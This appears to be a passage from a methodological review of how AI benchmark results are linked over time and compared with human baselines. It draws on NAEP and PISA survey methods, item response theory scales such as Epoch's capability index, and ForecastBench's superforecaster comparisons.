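They started from 61 reports that major AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that at least five of the reports had used, and added others to cover types that were missing. For each of the resulting 60 benchmarks, they compared the best score with the fifth-best:

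R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the differences among the top five models' scores. The 29 benchmarks counted as saturated have an index of at least 0.7. The index does not include human scores. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can have a high index without high scores. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%.

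The number of benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues count as saturated depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. They treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that very large tests would not dominate. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives a saturation index of 0.92, or "very high". With all 500 questions in the formula, the index would be about 0.14, or "low". When they checked the effect of using the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking stayed similar. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

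The finding about hidden data is based on 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones. If about half of each group were saturated, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be roughly 37 percentage points. A sample of this size could easily miss an effect even if hiding the data reduced the saturation rate from 50% to 20%. "No detectable effect" would have described the result more accurately than "no protective effect".

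The researchers also classified benchmarks as private based only on whether the questions and answers were publicly accessible, so a benchmark would still count as private if every major developer had received all of its questions many times. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so evaluators have to send them the questions. ARC Prize tested Astra on a set called "Semi-Private", and the adapter run passed its games through OpenAI's systems. The study cannot show whether questions that no developer has ever received would last longer.

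Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether keeping questions secret works. Leading models may all answer a question correctly because they have become more capable, even if it has stayed secret. Of the benchmarks released within the 24 months before the study, 43% were already saturated by its measure. The anchors for a long series would therefore have to include questions far too hard for current systems, so that some are still informative several waves later.

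The evidence that expert curation makes benchmarks last longer is also weak. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated at comparable ages, but they acknowledge that age could still explain part of the difference. One of their examples of a durable benchmark is ARC-AGI, but their entry for it cites both the 2019 and 2025 versions, so it may have lasted partly because its tasks were replaced. The first version has not lasted, since the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

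### Are hard questions running out?

If expert curation does help, the reason may be that experts write harder questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that such questions are a resource that AI progress uses up. In their model, the power of a question to distinguish between leading systems is

φ(difficulty − capability of the best systems) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is largest when a question's difficulty matches the capability of the best systems, and smaller when the question is too easy or too hard. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much developers or their models have learned about the question. As AI improves, easy questions stop separating systems, and few people can write the ones that still do. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, which implies that each further advance in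 AI makes it more expensive to replace questions that are no longer useful. They add that private test makers will invest too little, because most of the benefit of a good test goes to others.

The first part of the argument agrees with item response theory. When discrimination is 1, the information a question gives about a test-taker's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, which is ideal, and 0.0475 at 95%. A question that a system gets right 95% of the time therefore gives about a fifth as much information as an ideal question, so about five of them can replace one ideal question. This may help explain why Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in larger tests. At 99%, however, it takes about 25 questions to replace one, and even a few errors in the answer key would hide the remaining differences.

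The problem is less severe for comparisons with people than for rankings of AI systems. Suppose AI leads experts by 3 logits. On questions that AI gets right half the time, experts would succeed only 5% of the time, so these questions reveal little about the experts. Questions with a difficulty halfway between the experts' level and AI's, which AI gets right 82% of the time and experts 18%, measure the gap equally well with about half as many questions. Test makers can therefore use easier questions to track the gap than to find the best of the latest models.

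The assumption about rising costs has weaker support. Esposito and Zhang use pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires them to train and evaluate AI. The premium over pay in their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for people who did the hardest quarter of tasks than for those who did the easiest quarter, so harder work costs more per hour. To show that costs accelerate, Esposito and Zhang would need the full cost of writing and checking questions at several levels of difficulty, with difficulty measured by how AI performs on the questions. Their measure of difficulty instead combines ratings, completion times and variation in quality, and the work it covers includes much besides writing test questions. They say the relationship between evaluators' credentials and the difficulty of their questions still needs research.

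ARC-AGI also challenges the assumption that difficult questions need elite experts. A small studio of game developers created ARC-AGI-3 without using specialist knowledge, and most of its games take people only a few minutes. Leading AI systems nevertheless scored below 1% at first. These tasks cannot replace expert questions in a comparison with chemists or mathematicians, because they do not test what those experts know. They may also not stay difficult for AI any longer than expert questions do, since Astra reached 62.7% in the Standard harness within six months of the test's release.

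Exposure spoils a question for every later AI system that trains on it, but an obsolete question, one that has become too easy for the best systems, can still measure experts, weaker systems and older models that someone has kept. Esposito and Zhang recommend secret question pools combined with public rules for how the questions are written, checked and retired. Their model only assumes that publishing questions increases exposure, and the eight private benchmarks in the saturation study are too few to settle how much secrecy would help. A direct test would compare the same new models' scores on two matched sets of questions, one that developers had received in earlier waves and one that they had never received.

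## Repeating the same tasks with matched samples of people

The most direct way to make results comparable over time is to keep the same tasks, define who counts as an expert, and test a new sample of such people in every wave. Suppose AI scores 50% and experts score 70% in the first wave. Three years later, on the same tasks and under the same conditions, AI scores 65% and a new sample of experts scores 66%. The gap has shrunk by 19 points, from 20 to 1. AI's higher score accounts for 15 of those points and the experts' lower score for 4, though some of either change may be due to chance. The benchmarks described so far do not allow this calculation, because nobody gave the original tasks to a second sample of people chosen by the same rule.

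Education researchers have been giving the same tasks to matched samples of people for more than fifty years. To find out whether 13-year-olds read better today than in 1971, they have to separate changes in the children from changes in the test.

### How school surveys do it

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969. Its long-term trend assessment tests students aged 9, 13 and 17, and goes back to 1971 in reading and 1973 in mathematics. NCES, the US education statistics agency, says this is the part of NAEP to use for measuring change over long periods.

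*Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) describes how NAEP samples and tests students. Each wave uses a new sample of students who fit a written definition. The 13-year-olds, for example, are students born in a particular calendar year, and they take the test in autumn. Staff divide the questions among several booklets, and each student gets one booklet with about 45 minutes of questions. This is enough because NAEP reports results only for groups, so it does not need an accurate score for each student.

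After each of the early assessments, NAEP published some questions and kept the rest secret for later waves. It released about half of the first mathematics questions and never used them again. The secret questions served as anchor items to link the waves. For 17-year-olds' reading, there were 71 of these in 1980, 53 in 1984 and 87 in 1988. A student can remember only a few questions after a test, but an AI developer usually receives them all.

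The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), run by the OECD, does something similar across countries. The 2025 round tested more than 760,000 students, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*. The target population is 15-year-old students in grade 7 or above. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) includes part-time students, vocational trainees and students at foreign schools in this group. In AI research, Romero and colleagues use published PISA questions to calibrate scales of task demand.

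PISA also requires that at least 85% of the schools first selected, weighted by their number of 15-year-olds, agree to take part. A country with a rate between 65% and 85% can still qualify by using replacement schools, and the OECD pairs every selected school with two similar ones for this purpose. Expert baselines for AI usually rely on volunteers, so nobody can calculate a participation rate for them.

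For comparisons over time, the OECD requires enough common questions between waves, and these questions must keep their measurement properties. It then adds the link error to the uncertainty of any change:

standard error of change = √(sampling error₁² + sampling error₂² + link error²)

Suppose the sampling error is 3 points in each wave and the link error is 4 points. The standard error of the change is then √(9 + 9 + 16), or about 5.8 points. Testing every student in the country would remove the sampling error but leave the 4 points of link error, because link error comes from the choice of questions, as Robitzsch and Lüdtke explain.

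The OECD also uses link errors to account for changes in procedure. In 2015, it made computers the main way of taking PISA and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong. If PISA reported simple percentages, a student who got 12 of 20 questions right and never reached the last three would score 60% under the old rule and 71% under the new one. The OECD did not recalculate its older results, but treated the changes as extra uncertainty about the trend. AI evaluators must also decide whether to count unreached tasks as wrong when a system uses up its computing budget.

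### The reading anomaly of 1986

In 1987, NAEP staff compiled the 1986 reading results and found that scores had dropped sharply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds and risen slightly among 13-year-olds. According to Haertel, the drop for 17-year-olds was too steep to be credible. NAEP delayed the results for months while it looked for the cause.

The Educational Testing Service, which took over NAEP in 1983, had redesigned the assessment. Between 1984 and 1986, many questions moved to different places in the booklets and had different questions around them. In 1986, students also took the test 22 days earlier in the year and answered more questions about their backgrounds.

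Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes to the test, or estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. The 1984 students had taken one version and the 1986 students another, so the data could not separate a change in the test from a change in the students.

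The US Education Department appointed a panel of 15 experts, chaired by Haertel. Education Week's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988) reports that most of them blamed changes in the test's design and administration. The gap between strong and weak students had widened, which suggested to them that the changes had mainly hurt weaker students. They also suspected that the 1984 scores had been too high. Stricter graduation rules may have led more students to drop out, which would have raised the average among the 17-year-olds who stayed.

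Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed, arguing that the declines were real and that changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics, had caused them. Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain so large a drop. Both positions were plausible, and the data from 1984 and 1986 were not enough to show which was right.

NAEP settled most of the dispute with an experiment. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) described the plan to give both the 1984 and the 1986 test to students in the 1988 sample. Any difference in scores between the two versions, beyond chance, would then have to come from the test.

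The results appeared in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the new analysis showed that scores fell only slightly from 1984 to 1986 at all three ages, and returned to the 1984 level in 1988. Scores for 13-year-olds had at first seemed to rise. Chall was therefore partly right that reading had got worse, but a decline caused by years of different teaching would be unlikely to have disappeared in two years. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues concluded that most of the original drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. They acknowledged that the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP still withheld the 1986 scores.

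Item response theory helps explain how moving questions within a test could look like a loss of ability. In the formula used earlier, a student's chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty. Suppose a question moves to a part of the booklet where students are more rushed, which makes it 0.2 units harder. Students will get it right less often, and analysts who still use the old difficulty will conclude that ability has fallen by 0.2 units. If the difficulty of most questions shifts in the same direction, testing more students will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias.

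The 1990 report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. *Context Effects*, part of NAEP's technical documentation, calls for presenting trend questions in identical forms, with identical timing and conditions.

For AI, this means keeping more than the wording of the tasks the same. A new harness, a different order of tasks or a shorter time limit can change the scores of both systems and people. Such an error might barely affect an estimate of how fast AI is improving, because AI scores have risen so quickly. It matters much more for human scores, because their real change over a few years is likely to be small.

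### When the measure has to change

Haertel points out that Albert Beaton, who wrote the rule, said in his next sentence that following it precisely was impossible in practice. The law requires some changes. By 2004, for instance, NAEP had to accommodate students with disabilities and those still learning English. Questions also go out of date. The first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included using a slide rule, and NAEP suspended its long-term trend in science because much of the content was obsolete. In 1994, three of its 195 reading questions seemed to function differently than before, and staff had to treat them as new.

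Zwick (1992) says one of the basic dilemmas of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is that it has to measure change while keeping up with advances in teaching and testing. NAEP has therefore run two series. It keeps the long-term trend assessment as stable as possible, while the main assessment follows the curriculum and starts new scales and trend lines when the changes are too large to continue the old ones. People who evaluate AI could similarly keep running an old test alongside its replacement.

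When NAEP has to change a procedure within a series, it runs a bridge study, which means conducting the assessment twice at the same time, once under the old procedure and once under the new one. The difference shows what the change itself did. The 2004 bridge study gave these reading scores for 9-year-olds:

| Position among 9-year-olds | Old procedure | New procedure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
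| 10th percentile | 169 | 162 | −7 |
| Average | 219 | 216 | −3 |
| 90th percentile | 264 | 263 | −1 |

The new procedure excluded fewer students with disabilities, so it mainly affected lower scores. Adding 3 points to everyone's new score would have corrected the average but not the scores of the weakest or strongest students. NAEP therefore reported both sets of results for 2004 and started a new trend line.

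The same problem would be more serious in a comparison between people and AI. A shorter time limit might lower experts' scores by 10 points without affecting a fast AI system's score. If evaluators measured this effect only in people but corrected both sides' scores for it, the gap would appear to change when it had not. They would need a bridge study for each side, in which both experts and AI systems take the old and new versions. This requires keeping some of the old systems available, and developers often withdraw them.

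Comparisons also become less reliable as they depend on more bridges. NAEP tests fewer students under the old procedure, so each adjustment is somewhat imprecise, and Haertel notes that these errors accumulate. If each of four adjustments adds an independent error of 2 points, the combined error is √4 × 2, or 4 points.

### Fresh samples or the same people

NAEP and PISA test different students each time, but evaluators of AI could retest the same panel of experts. This removes chance differences between samples. If people's results in two waves correlate at 0.8, a panel measures the average change as precisely as two separate samples that are each five times as large.

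Members of a panel that is tested repeatedly remember tasks and get used to the format, and some drop out, so the panel's results can change even if the profession doesn't. A group of chemists recruited in 2026 will have ten more years of experience in 2036, so its average will no longer represent working chemists. Retesting the group can show whether those people improved, but evaluators need a fresh sample to find out how good chemists are now.

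The human level can still change when each test uses a fresh sample. Average PISA reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, according to The Indian Express. In *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, the OECD reports that mathematics scores fell by 22 points and science scores by 7. The OECD draws each sample to represent the same defined population, but the students in that population have changed.

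This affects any comparison that uses percentiles. The 2025 reading average was 461, so the 2015 average was about 489. An AI system that scored 489 in both years would have been at about the 50th percentile in 2015. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 points, the same system would be at about the 61st percentile in 2025 without having improved. The 61st percentile correctly describes where the system stands among 2025 students, but the 11-point rise is not AI progress. Because the survey keeps all its results on one scale, evaluators can avoid confusing the two by also comparing the system with the students of 2015.

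The membership of a group can change too. If AI takes over routine programming and the least skilled programmers leave the profession, the average skill of programmers will rise even if no individual improves. The NAEP panel suspected the same effect in the 1984 scores. Keeping the definition of the group fixed does not prevent this, so evaluators would have to record the age, training and experience of the people in each sample to notice it.

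### Judging computers on a test for adults

The OECD also runs the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which tests adults in literacy and numeracy. It used the survey's questions to assess AI in 2016 and 2021. In the second round, it asked experts whether computers could solve the questions, rather than testing AI systems directly, and compared the experts' answers with how adults had performed. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* concluded that AI could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy.

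The OECD had a large survey of adults but only opinions about AI. Its numeracy range is 31 percentage points wide, so even a sizeable improvement in AI between two rounds could be hard to detect.

Any difference between the 2016 and 2021 ratings also depends on the judges. New judges might be more generous than the old ones, and returning judges might have changed their minds about what counts as solving a problem, much as Chatbot Arena's voters became harder to please. Keeping the same judges would rule out the first but not the second. The OECD could check for both by asking the judges in each new round to also rate the previous round's technology. A difference between those ratings and the original ones would show that the standard had changed.

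The experts expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026, according to Media and Learning's *OECD report warns of education falling behind technology in new publication*. If they were right, later rounds would show changes among adults but no further progress in AI. NAEP can reuse questions for decades partly because children's abilities change slowly, but AI improves too fast for that.

### DeepMind's representative sample

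The proposal by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind applies several of these survey methods to AI. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would test each faculty with several private tasks that vary in format and difficulty, and an independent third party would audit the tasks and results.

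A large, representative sample of educated adults would take the same tasks as the system, and the result for each faculty would be the percentage of them the system outperforms. A system above the 50th percentile in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost everyone. Burnell and colleagues also mention a stricter test, equaling the best person in the sample, but they note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The maximum also tends to rise as the sample grows, so it would be a poor measure for comparing rounds with different numbers of people.

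The protocol describes one human baseline. It does not set a date for a second sample, reserve anchor items or explain how to link new tasks to old ones. Burnell and colleagues also expect to revise their list of faculties as AI develops, and every revision would require new tasks. The protocol could still become the first wave of a series, but someone would have to choose the anchor items before it began and keep them secret afterwards.

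A representative sample also contains very few experts in any field. If one adult in 2,000 is a research chemist, a random sample of 1,000 adults has a 61% chance of including none. The 99th percentile of that sample is roughly the tenth-best person, so an AI system could score at that level on chemistry questions and still know less than an ordinary chemist.

Survey designers usually oversample small groups, recruiting more members than a group's share of the population calls for and giving each less weight in the overall average. Haertel suggests this for NAEP. Someone evaluating AI could add 100 chemists to the general sample, report their results separately, and count them together as half a person in a population average based on 1,000 adults.

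### Cost and scarce specialists

Repeated surveys can be expensive, as NAEP's history shows. Its founders wanted to test young adults and 17-year-olds who had left school, but budget cuts ended testing of both groups within a few years. By the time Haertel wrote in 2016, officials had postponed that year's long-term trend assessment to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for budgetary reasons.

Survey designers have found several ways to spend less. One is to test less often, as NAEP's governing board recommended in 1996 for the long-term trend assessment. This would suit AI comparisons, since experts as a group probably change more slowly than AI does. Evaluators could test new systems every few months and new people every few years. Surveys can also share the work of recruitment, and Haertel proposes doing this by combining the samples for NAEP's two series.

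Dividing the questions among participants would save even more when the tasks are long. Sixty tasks of four hours each would take one expert 240 hours, which few would accept. If each expert does three tasks, the work takes 12 hours per person, and 100 experts still provide five attempts at every task. Evaluators would learn little about any individual, but they don't need individual scores to make a comparison with experts as a group. Evaluators would have to assign the tasks at random, because experts who choose their own will tend to pick the ones they can do.

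These methods reduce the cost, but they don't increase the number of experts. PISA can select schools from a large population and replace some of those that refuse. An evaluator who invites 300 specialists and gets 30 volunteers cannot assume that the volunteers are typical, and replacing the other 270 with more volunteers does not help. Defining the group more broadly might be better, for example as chemists with a PhD instead of specialists in one kind of reaction, but the broader group would then do badly on tasks that only the specialists can do.

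Fresh samples from a small profession will also share some members, which makes them more like a panel. If a field has 300 specialists and 100 of them take part in each wave, about 33 people in the second sample will have taken part in the first. Evaluators can give these repeat participants tasks they have not seen before, or compare them with the newcomers on the same tasks to estimate how much practice helps. In a field with only a few dozen specialists, nearly everyone willing to take part will have done so after a wave or two.

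## Linking changing benchmarks statistically

School surveys can compare results over decades because they keep some questions unchanged and secret. AI evaluators may not need to do that, because they can link successive tests by giving both to the same model. Suppose a model scores 73% on an old test and 27% on a new one, or +1 and −1 in logits. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, the new one is 2 logits harder. A later model that never took the old test scores 50% on the new one, so its ability equals the new test's difficulty, and it would have scored about 88% on the old test. Evaluators can then retire the old test and use the later model to link the new test to a third.

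With this method, each test only has to stay informative until some models have taken both it and its successor. Epoch AI compares the idea to chess ratings, which put players who have never met on one scale and can also rate puzzles. The method also takes little extra work, since the scores already exist.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied this idea to scores that Epoch AI had collected. Epoch had run a few of the benchmarks itself, with a consistent setup, and took the other scores from outside sources whose harnesses varied. The researchers dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark to another. The remaining scores cover about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. To predict any score, they use

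score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question and the benchmark's slope in place of the question's discrimination. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can do most of the others.

The scores alone do not determine the scale. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would adding 5 to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore assign a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense in which each question has two possible answers. A one-unit increase in capability raises the predicted score by one logit on WinoGrande and by two logits on a benchmark with a slope of 2.

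A computer then starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The fit estimates 253 numbers (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two fixed values) and usually takes a few seconds. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, is 2.65. Capabilities rise steadily by about 0.55 units a year, a trend the fit does not assume because it uses no release dates.

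### How robust is the scale?

The estimated speed of progress stays similar under several changes to the method. Ho and colleagues estimated it 100 times, randomly dropping some of the benchmarks each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to fix the zero and unit changed little. Straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve did.

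They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that major developers report than on those they do not. This difference is about a fifth of a year's progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The check gives no clear evidence of tuning, but it cannot rule out a modest amount.

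The assumption that one number describes a model is only roughly right. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A model's estimated capability therefore depends partly on which benchmarks Epoch AI happened to collect. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new questions.

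The scale is least reliable for new benchmarks, because the models that link them to older ones tend to score near zero on them. Suppose GPT-5 scores 2% on a new benchmark, which is −3.9 logits. The benchmark's difficulty would be about 6.5 if its slope is 1, but about 3.6 if its slope is 4. If models improve by 0.55 units a year, they would reach 50% after seven years in the first case and in under two in the second. Scores from several models narrow this range only if they differ by more than chance. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

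### Why the published scores move

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the same approach to data that Epoch keeps updating, and rescales the scores to make them easier to read. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8, o1 at 142.3 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the original scale is roughly 23 points on the index. In September 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167.

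A later Epoch table gives o1 a score of 142.7 instead of 142.3. A model's score can change like this without a retest. When other models are tested on a benchmark that o1 also took, their results change the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope, which changes o1's estimated capability. The 0.4-point shift equals about ten days of progress at the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year.

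Larger changes to the data have larger effects. In the main analysis by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65. Including data from before 2023 lowers its score to 2.61 and the estimated speed of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's version, which uses a different set of benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 2.81. The spread of 0.2 units equals more than four months of progress, so a comparison over time should take all its numbers from a single fit.

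Epoch has since also changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the results depend on how Epoch treats perfect scores. The S-curve never reaches 100%, so analysts working in logits have to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. Replacing it with 99% gives 4.6 logits, while 99.9% gives 6.9. This choice will matter more often as more benchmarks saturate.

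None of these refinements adds a human reference point. The index links benchmarks only through AI models, so it can show that GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4, but not where a chemist would rank relative to them.

### Adding people as if they were models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add the missing reference points. It used human scores from the literature to enter groups of people into the data as "pseudo-models", then refitted the scale. A group with scores on some of the benchmarks then gets a capability estimate, just as a model would. For its main analysis, the Lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks and kept mainly technical and scientific ones.

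| Group | Capability | Scores that the Lab lists for it |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

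The order looks sensible. It implies that the best AI models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The Lab predicts that AI will reach the level of the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but urges caution about this date.

Each group's capability depends on two to four scores, which have all the problems of the original baselines. For example, the two groups of experts on GPQA Diamond scored 81.2% and 69.7%, a difference of 0.63 logits. GPT-4 and o1 scored 39% and 77% on the same questions, and their capabilities of 1.60 and 2.28 imply a slope of roughly 2.5 logits per unit of capability. On this benchmark alone, switching between the two groups would move the expert level by about 0.25 units. AI takes more than five months to improve by that much, so the date on which it "passed experts"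 would move by about as long.

The committee's figure is even less reliable. Its FrontierMath score pools the results of eight teams that never worked together, and its 79.6% on PRBench Finance measures how often human expert graders agreed with one another, rather than how well experts score on the test.

The Top Performer group combines one mathematician with one top GeoBench player. The mathematician's 90% cannot explain why the group ranks so far above GPT-5, because leading models already score 98% or more on MATH-500, a sample of the same test. The GeoBench player probably accounts for most of the group's 4.53, so a forecast of when AI will reach "top performers" in technical and scientific skills seems to depend mostly on one person's ability to recognize places. GeoBench is also one of the benchmarks that the formula predicts worst.

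### Why average people outranked experts

When the Lab included all 38 benchmarks, the fit ranked the average human above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts. This happened because the groups had taken different tests. The restored benchmarks include SimpleBench, on which nine ordinary people averaged 83.7%, and a test of visual physics on which three volunteers got everything right. These tasks are easy for people but were hard for AI. Because the fit estimates difficulty mostly from AI scores, it rates ordinary people who score well on them as exceptionally capable.

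Suppose AI scores put a common-sense test at difficulty 2.5 with a slope of 1. A group that took only this test and scored 84% would be placed 1.7 units higher, at 4.2. Experts would presumably do at least as well, but they didn't take the test. Their scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU put them lower, near 2.5.

The Lab thinks missing data probably caused the reversal, and it tested this by filling some of the gaps with its own guesses. Most expert groups then moved back above the average human, although the average human's capability remained implausibly high. This supports the Lab's explanation of the order among people, but only weakly, because the Lab chose the added scores itself.

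More human data would not settle where people stand relative to AI. Even if every group took every benchmark, average people might still beat a model on SimpleBench and lose to it on MMLU. A single number averages these results, so it depends on how many benchmarks of each kind are in the data. Removing the common-sense benchmarks restores the expected order among people, but it also removes tasks on which people do unusually well. The claim that AI passed experts in 2025 therefore applies only to the remaining kinds of tasks. The Lab states this limit and is working on a version with several scales.

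The removal may also have changed the scale's zero and unit. WinoGrande, which sets both on the original scale, is on the Lab's list of tests that are easy for people. If the Lab removed it, another benchmark had to set them, and the Lab's numbers are not directly comparable with those of Ho and colleagues.

### Superforecasters and questions that expire

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, links a real group of human experts to later AI systems. It asks for the probability that an event will happen, such as inflation expectations rising by a certain date. Models cannot have memorized the answers, because the events have not happened yet. But each question expires when its answer is known, so no later system can take the same test.

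The experts are superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 of them made forecasts in a single round on 21 July 2024. AI systems have answered new questions every two weeks since then.

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. A low average may reflect skill or easy questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes separate methods for ForecastBench's two kinds of questions.

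"Dataset questions" come from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. For these, a statistical model splits each score into a part for the forecaster and a part for the question. If a system scored 0.05 worse on a second set of questions than on the first, that counts as evidence that the second set was harder. Chains of systems that answered more than one set connect the superforecasters to the newest models. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues call the comparison between them "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

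An old model cannot serve as a permanent link here. Its knowledge goes out of date, so its forecasts get worse each year even if its software never changes. The adjustment would attribute this decline to harder questions and make newer systems look better than they are. ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past the end of its training data, as Dominus notes. This makes the chain longer, because covering the 25 months from July 2024 to August 2026 takes at least three successive models.

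ForecastBench takes "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and treats their current estimate as a price. On each question, it subtracts the price's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 resolved market questions from the 2024 round, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. An AI system that beats the market by the same amount on later questions gets the same adjusted score.

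This link depends on a forecaster's advantage over the market being the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that forecasters instead do better relative to the market when the price is close to 50%. But the effect is small among the strongest forecasters, and correcting for the mix of questions in 2024 would move the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

Market prices will also become more accurate if traders start to use good AI forecasts. A forecaster of the same skill would then have a smaller advantage over the market, so recent AI systems would face a tougher standard than the superforecasters did in 2024. Comparing each system with the market price on its own questions cannot detect this change, because the market's Brier score falls both when the market improves and when the questions get easier.

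### A human score that fell without new forecasts

ForecastBench now publishes its results as a Brier Index, on which higher is better. Dominus reconstructs the formula for market questions:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average market score + adjusted score))

The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed at about −0.0173 throughout 2026. The average market score across all market questions so far rose from 0.056 in April to 0.077 in August as harder questions entered the pool. The superforecasters' index therefore fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of them had made a new forecast.

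The change also hid most of the progress in AI. The best AI system had an index of 75.8 in April, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting. In August, the best had 76.6, an apparent gain of less than one point. Running the formula backwards gives adjusted scores of about +0.002 for April and −0.022 for August. The best AI system went from slightly worse than the market to clearly better, and from behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead.

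Some of that gain may be luck, since the top place goes to the best of several hundred entries. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that, with enough evaluations, one system will eventually pass the human score by chance.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, which combines forecasts from several models, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. One-sided tests found only weak evidence that any of them was less accurate than the superforecasters, with p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for the others.

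Two forecasters can differ in skill even when the p-value for their difference is large. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions runs from about −0.035 to −0.002, so their true advantage over the market could be twice the measured one or close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also says the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

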